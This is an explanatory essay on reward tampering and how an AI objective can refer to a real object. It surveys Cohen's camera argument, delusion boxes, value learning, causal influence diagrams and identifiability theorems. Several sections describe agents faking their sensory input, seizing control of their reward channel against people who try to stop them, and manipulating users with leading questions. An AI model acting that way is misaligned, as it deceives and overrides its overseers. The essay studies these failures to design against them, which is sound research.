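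The cap seems the most promising of these, because the learner's concept of a strawberry would have to be more complicated to include a model of a person. But too tight a cap could exclude real but unusual strawberries, and a designer would have to know roughly how complicated the right concept is. Taking this whole approach also means accepting that causal signals are not enough, because requiring the explanation to concern the object on the pedestal is a type constraint, though a broad one.

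### The box and the camera

Much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on mistakes in the labels. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could reach the same conclusion even with perfect feedback. Their idealised agent learns about its goal from what it observes. If its makers send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

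Cohen explains the argument to Hear This Idea with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen:

- on the *distal* hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box;
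- on the *proximal* hypothesis, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward follows the paper, so the distal hypothesis is false. From then on, the best way to get reward is to control what the camera sees and make sure that nobody interferes. Cohen lists six assumptions behind this conclusion:

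1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and seeks information when the information is worth its cost.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
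6. If it can win a contest against less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, it probably will.

The first four are enough to lead the agent to run the test. For example, suppose it earns 0.6 per step by improving the world and could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera's view. To run the test, it forgoes five steps of reward, or 3 in total. If it gives the proximal hypothesis only a 1% chance, testing gains it $0.01 \times 0.4 = 0.004$ per future step on average, so the test is worthwhile if it cares about more than 750 future steps. An agent that looks only 100 steps ahead would not run it. Cohen therefore recommends short-sighted agents as one remedy, though he warns that an agent that cares only about the next hour might try to stop the clock that ends it.

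The argument depends most on the third assumption, which Cohen says fails for some systems. For a program that only plays chess, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates chess games, so the program would spend no effort on the second. The more complex hypothesis incurs the same prior penalty as in the strawberry example. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its work.

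One of the podcast's hosts suggests holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that the makers need a way to tell it, such as a second button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the second button", and still fits. Each correction makes the proximal hypothesis longer, and Cohen wonders whether enough of them could make an agent disregard it. On the earlier figures, a correction that added 20 bits would halve the hypothesis's prior probability twenty times. This would matter a lot for an agent that sees no mistakes and hasn't yet run the test, but hardly at all after the test.

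### Reward that shapes an agent without becoming its goal

These arguments tend to describe an agent that wants reward, as a dog wants treats. On the podcast Hear This Idea, the host raises an objection to Cohen from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes what an agent does without necessarily becoming its goal. The host compares training to dog breeding. A breeder picks the puppy that does best at some task, breeds from it, and repeats this for generations. The dogs get better at the task, but none of them needs to know or care about the breeder's standard.

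The update rule for the strawberry agent supports Turner. It strengthens only what the agent has done, so if the agent never pressed the button during training, the rule never directly reinforced pressing it. The agent might understand that pressing the button would produce reward and still keep fetching fruit.

Cohen gives two replies. The first is that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. The second involves an agent that plays one new video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to find out during the first few attempts what earns points in this game. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as information about its goal, and it can interfere with whatever it observes. Cohen thinks much valuable work is like this. He adds that a chess program that "just wants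 to win at chess" is the same as one that "believes reward comes from winning". He uses the second description because it draws attention to how strong a bias the program must have.

The hosts raise evolution as a counterexample, because it selected people for leaving descendants and most people don't aim at that. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on real lives, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world could use it to test an agent in situations that have never occurred, and correct the agent there.

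Cohen's video-game case is convincing for agents that must discover each new task through feedback. It is less convincing for an agent that gets its tasks in writing, because such an agent can learn what a new task is without reward. The argument from imagined situations could favour either side, since a designer could also use such situations to train an agent away from tampering. Turner's objection also limits Yudkowsky's argument. The 81 bits measure how well a hypothesis predicts presses, but an agent could model User2's button as accurately as possible without using that model to choose its goal.

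### Reward as evidence of success

Another reply is that an agent that thinks carefully about its reward need not try to maximise it. Reward can both define success and provide evidence of it. In standard reinforcement learning it does both, since the agent learns to maximise the same number that it observes. A designer could instead define success as some unobserved quantity $\theta$ and treat the reward as a noisy reading of it, $r = \theta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error. An agent that maximised the expected value of $\theta$ would gain nothing by tampering with $r$, and would lose information about $\theta$.

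In the strawberry case, let $\theta$ be 1 if there is a strawberry on the pedestal and 0 if there isn't, and suppose that the agent starts out thinking either equally likely. User2 presses the button 99% of the time when there is a strawberry and 1% of the time when there isn't. If she presses it, the probability of a strawberry rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 0.99$$

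If the agent presses the button itself, the press was certain either way, so the probability stays at 0.5. The experiment that earlier confirmed the button hypothesis now gives the agent no evidence about whether it has succeeded.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) take a similar view of hand-written reward functions. A designer usually chooses a reward that gives good behaviour in the training situations they have in mind. The researchers therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and infer the true objective from the reward together with the situations it was written for. Their agent plans cautiously in unfamiliar situations where the possible objectives conflict. They report that this can reduce harmful side effects and exploitation of badly specified rewards.

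This view answers Cohen and colleagues only if something other than the reward determines what $\theta$ is. In the calculation above, the designer stipulated that $\theta$ was about a strawberry on the pedestal. If the designer had said only that $\theta$ was "whatever the reward is evidence of", the candidates would again have included User2's belief and the button press, and the button press would have fitted the rewards best. Inferring the objective, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do, still means choosing from a range of possible objectives, and a designer who wants to exclude the button has to leave it out of that range or give it a low enough prior.

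## Designs that give an objective a type

A designer can also exclude the button by choosing what the objective takes as its input. An objective can score a reward, an observation, a state of the environment or a latent variable in a learned model. For the strawberry agent, these would be the number that User2's button sends, the webcam image, the presence of a strawberry on the pedestal, and the variable in the agent's world-model that stands for the strawberry. Programmers call the kind of input a function accepts its type. Choosing the type mainly addresses depth ambiguity, because it specifies which link of the causal chain counts but not which kind of thing counts at that link.

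### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what agents with different objectives would do if they could control their own senses. They imagined a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the world. A photograph taped over the agent's webcam would be a crude version. If the world sends the observation $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$, where $d$ is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first, $d$ leaves every observation unchanged.

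Ring and Orseau's agents are idealised planners that differ mainly in what they score.

*Reward.* One agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations, so it would program the box to report 1 every time. Let $p$ be its confidence that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, so the agent will use the box once $p > 1/(2-\bar r)$. If it expects an average reward of 0.6 without the box, this threshold is about 71%.

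*Observation.* Another agent has to make a certain sequence of observations, such as images of a strawberry arriving on the pedestal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If fetching a real strawberry takes ten steps and faking the images with the box takes three, the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128.

An agent that scores its own predictions also uses the box, because it can program the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has no reason to keep using the box, since it learns little from observations it has programmed itself. However, this design doesn't help a designer who wants the agent to pursue something other than knowledge, such as strawberries.

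An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can alter the agent's program, a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

An objective about the state of the environment would give an agent no reason to fake an image of a strawberry on the pedestal, because a fake image doesn't put one there. But an agent with a webcam has to infer that state from its images, so in practice the designer has to define the objective on a latent variable.

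| Input to the objective | Strawberry example | Can the agent satisfy it by altering its senses? | What someone must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward | the number from the button | yes | how to compute the reward |
| observation | the webcam image | yes | which images count |
| state of the environment | a strawberry on the pedestal | no | which states count, in terms the agent can use |
| latent variable | the model's variable for the strawberry | not while the model represents the tampering correctly | how to find the variable |

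### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute its utility from the variables in that model. He compared this with how he cares about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from that belief. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs, because he knows the film is make-believe.

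In his first worked example, the environment has three hidden variables, each either 0 or 1:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

Here $\oplus$ gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and $s$ takes the opposite value from the rule 1% of the time. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and scores a point whenever it guesses $r$ correctly. It can also overwrite what it sees, which makes this a small delusion box.

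While the agent keeps watching, it can always guess correctly, because $r$ repeats the previous value of $s$. If it overwrote its observations, it would have to rely on forecasts, which would be about 98% reliable after four steps and would fall towards 50% as unexpected changes in $s$ accumulated. It therefore doesn't overwrite them. The 1% matters because in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would have no need to keep observing. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) allows that an agent might also try the box to find out how it works.

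The designer can't write "guess $r$", because the agent has no such variable until it has learned one. Hibbard's designer instead writes "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent looks for a match in its model. This fails if the model contains no such variable or more than one. For the physical world, Hibbard suggests specifications made of text, images, sounds or almost anything else, with objectives such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". He assumes that an algorithm can do the matching.

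Hibbard's design is in effect a hybrid theory of reference. The agent builds its model through causal contact with the world, and a description picks out one of the model's variables. The qua problem returns when the agent looks for a variable that matches the description, since pictures of strawberries also match fruit, red things and good plastic copies. The design also requires an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it. His evidence that such agents avoid delusion comes from small examples, and he does not claim a proof for a broad class of agents.

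### Learning what to value

A designer who can't describe the right variable might let the agent work out what its objective should be. Yudkowsky suggested this in 2001 under the name "external reference semantics". The AI would treat its current goals as a guess about something outside itself, and its programmers' statements as evidence about that thing. If a programmer misspoke, the AI could recognize the mistake instead of adopting it as a goal.

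Daniel Dewey gave a similar idea a mathematical form in 2011. As the LessWrong page *value learning* explains, his designer supplies a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each a probability, given everything the agent has done and observed. For each action $a$, the agent computes

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where $h$ is a possible history of actions and observations and $U$ is a utility function from the pool. It then takes the action with the highest total.

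*Value learners & wireheading* notes that the goal changes here through an abstract calculation, so the agent gains nothing by physically rewriting a stored goal. But the rule $P(U \mid h)$ determines which observations change the goal, so a bad rule can give the agent a reason to manipulate people.

For example, suppose that an agent learns its objective from User2's answers, and that she is equally likely to want apples or strawberries. The agent succeeds 90% of the time when it tries to fetch apples and 50% of the time when it tries to fetch strawberries. If it asks her neutrally, it will succeed $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ of the time. It could instead ask a leading question that always makes her say "apples". Under a rule that takes her answer at face value, this plan scores 90%, so the agent asks the leading question. Under a rule that treats a forced answer as no evidence,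 the probabilities stay at one half and the plan scores only 45%, so the agent asks neutrally.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values, which can give it a reason to manipulate the process. He finds that this problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but someone must still supply the right distribution. Dewey's utility functions also take histories of actions and observations as input, so even a value learner that had settled on one of them might satisfy it with faked images.

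### Paths from an action to a reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse many of these designs with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. The strawberry agent has at least three such paths:

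- action → pedestal → reward
- action → reward program → reward
- action → camera → image → reward

The agent's makers want it to use only the path through the pedestal. The diagram shows that the agent has no such reason to tamper if a design removes the other two paths, but only that it might have one if they remain.

In the researchers' example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program initially pays for rocks. If the agent visits the user, she corrects the program. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the payment for each object between −1 and +1. Agents of different designs behave differently in this game:

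| What the agent maximises | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| the reward it will receive | sets both payments to +1 and collects everything | a reward program it can't alter |
| the current program's score, allowing for later changes | avoids the user and collects rocks | a correct program from the start |
| the current program's score, ignoring later changes | lets the user correct it, then collects diamonds | a user who can correct it |
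| the user's true objective, which it has to infer | visits the user as soon as possible | a prior and a model of how her corrections depend on what she wants |
| what the program would have been if the agent had followed a harmless policy | collects diamonds | a harmless policy |

The agent that infers the user's true objective needs more than a causal signal. The user's objective is a latent variable, and the reward it would give is also unobservable. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent can't learn from its data how the user's corrections depend on what she wants, so the designer has to specify this. For the strawberry agent, the designer would have to specify how likely User2 is to press the button for each combination of scene and objective she might have, and what a press means if the agent caused it. One suggestion is to assume that users act roughly rationally, but this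 assumption doesn't cover evidence the agent has tampered with.

The design with a harmless policy avoids this difficulty. The agent can learn how people revise reward programs and predict what they would have done if the agent had not interfered. This specifies the program through its causes, as a causal theorist would like. But the program still needs an input, and if it takes images, misleading images can make it assign the wrong reward.

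In another version of the game, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. Everitt and colleagues point out that a program with access to the whole history of actions and observations could reward only one exact sequence of moves, but it would usually be easier to program those moves directly. They also consider Hibbard's proposal that the program read the agent's beliefs. This works if the program interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. The observations might not reveal this if, for example, someone always cleared the pedestal before a strawberry could go mouldy.

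The researchers conclude that combining these designs can, under reasonable assumptions, remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering. This result concerns only what an agent has reason to do, and they left it to experiments to test whether designers can make such beliefs readable.

### When the model changes

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the pedestal holds a strawberry and records this as (0.9, 0.1), where the first number is the probability of a strawberry. After further training, its new model might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that reads the first number would reward the opposite of what its makers intended, although nothing on the pedestal had changed. Everitt and colleagues describe designs that give an agent no reason to change how it records its beliefs, but ordinary training could still change this.

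A new model may also have no variable that corresponds to the old one. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states or objects an agent uses to describe its environment. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, its goal no longer determines which states are good.

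De Blanc's remedy is to translate the goal by comparing the structure of the two models. His method looks for two translations, one in each direction, and adjusts them as follows:

1. Translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back.
2. Compare this with the new model's own prediction for the same action.
3. Do the same in the other direction, and compare what the two models predict the agent will observe.
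4. Adjust both translations to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of his program matches the squares, counted from the left, as follows:

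| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| first (left end) | first (left end) |
| second | second |
| third | second (probability 0.503) or third (0.496) |
| fourth | third |
| fifth (right end) | fourth (right end) |

The utility of a new square is the average utility of the old squares it matches, weighted by these probabilities. If the old utilities were $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, the new ones are $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end.

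The same translation gives a less obvious answer for other goals. If the goal had been to stand on the third square, the new utilities would be $(0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)$. The agent would prefer the fourth square, which is one step from the right end, to the third, which is two steps from the left end. The original third square fit both descriptions, and the original goal did not specify which one mattered.

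De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only models that have finitely many states and share the same actions and observations, and it would take too much computation for large models. It also can't settle distinctions that were absent from the old model. Suppose a new model separates strawberries grown on plants from manufactured ones that look, taste and rot the same way. The method would translate both into the old "strawberry", even if the AI's makers would have rejected the manufactured ones.

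### Variables in other people's models

In the original post on *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes a similar difficulty between a person and an AI. People care about things in their own world-models, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, most of which they infer rather than sense. They care how these things actually are, not just how they appear. Someone might likewise want ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy this wish. Wentworth calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" outside the person's own model a type error, meaning that it gives a function an input of the wrong kind.

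The pointers problem is to specify what, if anything, in the world or in another world-model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and what that correspondence consists of. An AI that uses the person's model may predict badly, but a more accurate model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

Asking people for their opinion of outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. He ranks a world low if he notices mass graves in it, usually in pictures of news reports. He misses the massacres that nobody reported, so the AI may learn that he wants massacres kept out of the news.

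Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, convert a human objective into one that an agent's observations can score, which they call a "type cast":

$$\tilde u(h) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\,u(s) \mid h\,]$$

Here $u$ is the person's utility for what actually happens, $s$, and $h$ is the history the agent has recorded. If the history leaves a 90% chance that the strawberry is real, that history scores 0.9. This is a good standard for measuring how far an agent's objective differs from a person's. But it uses the true probabilities, $\mu$, which nobody has, and it assumes that the person's utility is already defined for states of the real world, which isn't the case in the ghost example.

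Wentworth thinks many human concepts correspond to something in the world. Even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one gives information about others. Research on natural latents tries to make this idea precise.

Vague concepts pose a harder problem than either trees or ghosts. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. Someone trying to help him could answer "yes", "no" or with a long explanation of moral status. The post warns that researchers might find an AI's concept of what they want and direct its planning towards it, but the concept could then develop in one of several ways as the AI learns more. It suggests training the AI on the intended target throughout, though this requires a good specification of the target.

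A commenter replies that language models already understand such questions because they learned from human text what people mean by souls and unicorns. This is a fair answer to the inference question, since a model may well be able to infer what the altruist means. But it does not explain how the model's objective comes to refer to the same thing.

### Finding the users first

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a design called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance). An AI's *precursors* are the agents who could have prevented it from running by acting differently. The AI looks for its precursors, decides which of them are its users, infers their objectives from what they do, and helps them, so nobody has to describe those objectives in advance.

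The causal relation alone would pick out too much, since the AI would also not be running without a power station. The type "agent" excludes the power station. Kosoy measures how well something pursues a utility function $U$ by how rarely a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well:

$$g = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}(U \mid \pi) \ge \mathbb{E}(U \mid A)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the candidate agent and $\pi$ is the random policy. If one policy in 1,000 does as well, $g$ is about 10 bits. The AI prefers explanations on which a precursor pursues a simple utility function well.

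The type does not single out the users, because a programmer's parents and a cleaner who could have pulled out the plug are also agents and precursors, so the design needs a classification step. The designer must supply the rule for that step, a measure of how simple a utility function is, and the range of policies to compare with. These are much more general than a description of a strawberry, so the designer may have a better chance of getting them right.

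PreDCA is a theoretical design for an idealised reasoner. It gives a type to the person who wants something rather than to the thing wanted, which moves the pointers problem into inferring what that person wants. In Kosoy's account, objectives are about which computations the world is running, and it is not obvious how to express a wish for fruit in those terms.

### Gliders and their explanations

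ARC's proposal for finding gliders inside a model of the game of life starts from a correlation between two sensors, and uses no description of a glider or rule about agents. The sensors sit 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps, but scientists observe this on 0.01%. They suspect that an object travels between the sensors and call it a glider, without knowing what it is made of. They then train a model to predict the sensor readings.

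ARC proposes to find the reason for the pattern inside the model. A simple explanation is that a glider, a certain arrangement of five cells, sometimes appears, nothing gets in its way, and it moves one cell diagonally every four steps. In a new case, one can check whether these events happened. If they did, a glider caused the readings. The explanation doesn't cover cases where the sensors fired by coincidence or because someone tampered with them.

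Several explanations may account for the same readings. ARC imagines that gliders produce 99.99% of the correlation and another pattern, an "acorn", produces the rest. The scientists require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of the correlation, and they reject a new case if *any* such explanation leaves it out. An explanation that omits acorns still covers 99.99%, so they reject acorns.

The method may also reject real gliders. If all the gliders in the training data had formed by chance, the usual explanation would not cover gliders from a "glider gun", a pattern that emits them. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of both sensors firing, which would be the passing glider, however it formed. ARC was not sure this would work.

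For a strawberry, the scientists would start from the fact that a certain colour, shape, flavour and arrangement of seeds tend to occur together. An object would count only if every explanation covering 99.9999% of this correlation also covered it. ARC expected the following results:

| Object on the plate | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| a strawberry that a robot picked in a field | yes, if the method can allow for unusual transport |
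| an imitation from a laboratory | no |
| a plant's berry grown from a copied genome | no |
| an exact atomic copy of a strawberry | no |

ARC first thought that rejecting the atomic copy was a mistake, but later decided the rejection was right. It compares the case to someone asking an AI to take him somewhere. The AI should not kill him and put a perfect copy at the destination. The comparison is convincing for people but less so for fruit, because someone who wants a strawberry to eat would probably accept an exact copy. A strawberry grown from a copied genome is also a strawberry in the usual sense.

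These cases suggest that the method has a hidden type constraint. The scientists choose which correlation to explain, which cases to trust and how much an explanation must cover, even though nobody has to write "fruit" and the model's own explanations separate strawberries from imitations. With a threshold of 99.9%, an explanation can leave out any source that produces less than one thousandth of the correlation. If wild strawberries were that rare in the trusted cases, the method could reject them. The threshold helps determine how broad the kind is, much as "species" or "animal" did when the woman named her cat.

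Errors in the trusted cases have a similar effect. Six wax strawberries among User2's 1,000 labelled scenes would be more than a thousandth of her positive cases. An explanation that had to cover 99.9% of those cases would have to include some wax ones, so a new wax strawberry might pass. If the requirement were 99.9999%, one such mistake in a million cases could matter.

ARC's method still has an advantage over a written category, because the scientists can choose correlations and check samples without knowing what a glider or a strawberry is made of. But the method needs an exact account of when an explanation covers a case, and when ARC published the example, it had one only for very simple explanations. ARC also had to prevent explanations from excluding a new case arbitrarily. Almost any case has some rare feature, such as an unusual arrangement of distant cells, and an explanation restricted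 to cases without that feature would still cover nearly all the training data. ARC hoped to rule out such explanations by their structure, but had not yet shown how.

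## Theorems on when data identify a hidden variable

Hibbard's design and ARC's method both rely on the AI having learned some structure that corresponds to a strawberry. Statisticians have studied for decades when observations determine a hidden variable and when several fit equally well. Most of their theorems address the inference question of what a learner can work out, and they specify the assumptions the learner needs.

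A statistical model is *identifiable* if different values of its parameters always predict different observations:

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \implies \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the distribution of observations that the model predicts with parameters $\theta$. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the definition with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough flips will reveal it. But suppose a computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. No number of flips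 can distinguish these two cases, even with a better learning algorithm.

### Two latents rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose strawberries vary in sweetness, $z_1$, and size, $z_2$, which are independent and Gaussian, each measured in standard deviations from the average. A learner sees only two sensor readings, $x$, each a weighted sum of sweetness and size. In matrix notation, $x = Az$, and the learner knows neither the weights $A$ nor the latents $z$.

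A second learner describes the same strawberries with the axes rotated by 45 degrees:

$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

No sensor reading can favour one learner over the other, for the following reasons:

1. The probability density of the original latents is $\frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$.
2. Squaring and adding the new latents gives $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$.
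3. A rotation does not stretch or shrink areas, so the density of the new latents is $\frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(w_1^2 + w_2^2)/2}$. They are also independent standard Gaussians.
4. If $R$ is the rotation, so that $w = Rz$, then $x = Az = (AR^{\top})w$. The second learner, using the weights $AR^{\top}$, predicts exactly the same readings.

Counting also suggests that the readings cannot fully determine $A$. Two Gaussian readings have only three numbers, two variances and one covariance, but $A$ contains four unknown weights.

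Suppose both learners receive the objective "maximise latent 1" and must choose between two strawberries. One has sweetness 2 and average size. The other has sweetness 1.5 and is 1.5 standard deviations smaller than average. The first learner scores them 2 and 1.5 and picks the sweeter one. The second learner scores them 1.41 and 2.12 and picks the smaller one. Both have followed the instruction, which is ambiguous until someone specifies whose latent 1 it refers to.

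The proof depends on sweetness and size following a bell curve. If they were instead spread evenly between fixed limits, a plot of all the strawberries would fill a square. On the rotated axes the same plot is a diamond, so a strawberry with an extreme $w_1$ must have a $w_2$ near zero. The rotated latents are no longer independent, so a learner that looks for independent latents can reject them. Independent component analysis is based on this idea. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that a mixture of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a learner can find the variables by looking for the least Gaussian combinations.

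*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves that for suitable linear mixtures, this approach recovers the latents except for their order, scale, sign and starting point. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that the result fails if even two of the latents are Gaussian. The unknown sign is a serious problem for an objective, because "maximise latent 1" could still mean "make strawberries as sour as possible".

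### A general impossibility result

A webcam image depends nonlinearly on facts about a strawberry. When latents can produce observations in nonlinear ways, being non-Gaussian no longer helps to identify them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) proves this for any two or more independent latents whose distribution has a density. There are infinitely many ways to replace the latents with new ones that have the same joint distribution, even though each new latent depends on every old one. Anything that can be predicted from the old latents can also be predicted from the new ones.

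For two latents, the rotation above gives a way to build such a replacement:

1. Replace each latent with its percentile. The percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the two Gaussians by 45 degrees, which leaves their distribution unchanged.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

An unsupervised learner, which gets unlabeled observations, therefore cannot tell the intended latents from thoroughly scrambled ones. Locatello and colleagues conclude that it needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some models over others, and that this preference must suit the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. Settings and random starting values seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not reliably pick out the good models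 without labels.

The theorem covers arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the theorem ignores any structure that real data may have, and that some methods may naturally recover the intended latents. In the strawberry task, the theorem applies to whatever the AI learned about the room before anyone pressed the button. It doesn't apply directly to the task itself, because User2's button presses are labels.

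### What interventions add

Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover hidden variables and the causal relations between them. They often use data from interventions, which change a hidden variable from outside. A *perfect* intervention cuts the variable off from its usual causes, while a *soft* one only changes how it depends on them.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) shows by example why one intervention may not be enough. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be independent random influences. In model A, latent 2 lowers latent 1, while in model B the latents are unrelated.

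| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| latent 1 | $z_1 = \varepsilon_1 - z_2$ | $z_1 = \varepsilon_1$ |
| latent 2 | $z_2 = \varepsilon_2$ | $z_2 = \varepsilon_2$ |
| observation 1 | $-2z_1 + 2z_2$ | $-2z_1 + 4z_2$ |
| observation 2 | $2z_1 - z_2$ | $2z_1 - 3z_2$ |

Substituting the first two rows into the last two gives $-2\varepsilon_1 + 4\varepsilon_2$ and $2\varepsilon_1 - 3\varepsilon_2$ in both models. The models therefore make the same predictions, even after an intervention that reduces the variance of latent 2. But an agent that had to raise latent 1 would lower latent 2 if it believed model A and leave latent 2 unchanged if it believed model B. A perfect intervention on latent 1 would distinguish the models, because in model A it would also remove part of latent 2's influence on the observations.

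Squires and colleagues prove that when the causal model and the mixing are both linear, one perfect intervention on each latent is enough to identify everything up to relabelling and a choice of units. In the worst case it is also necessary. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the linearity. They need two different perfect interventions on each latent, and they assume that:

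- the learner knows how many latents there are;
- the observations determine the latents exactly, through a smooth function that stays the same in every setting;
- each intervention affects one latent, though the learner need not know which;
- causal influences along different paths never cancel out by coincidence.

With only two latents, one intervention on each is enough, together with normal data and a condition that excludes finely tuned coincidences.

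Weaker data identify less about the hidden variables. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reports a case in which the learner can recover each latent only as a mixture of that latent and its direct causes. According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), interventions on several unknown latents at once can still identify all the latents in the linear case if they cut their targets off from their causes, but soft interventions, which leave those links in place, recover each latent only mixed with everything upstream of it. Ordinary variation between settings can replace deliberate experiments, but *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that the model must then restrict what may vary.

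In the strawberry case, someone could intervene on the berry by swapping it for a wax one, on User2's belief by telling her over an intercom, while her screen was off, what was on the pedestal, and on the press by pressing the button for her. The assumption most likely to fail is that the observations determine the latents. The webcam doesn't show what User2 believes, and its image doesn't distinguish a strawberry from a wax copy that looks perfect. Experiments on the berry could not help a learner whose sensors gave the same reading whatever the experimenter did.

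### What stays open for an objective

Suppose that all the assumptions hold. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes the remaining ambiguity as

$$\hat z_j = \psi_j\big(z_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

where $\hat z_j$ is a latent that the learner has found, $\pi$ is an unknown reordering and each $\psi_j$ is an unknown reversible function. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no further data from interventions could remove this ambiguity.

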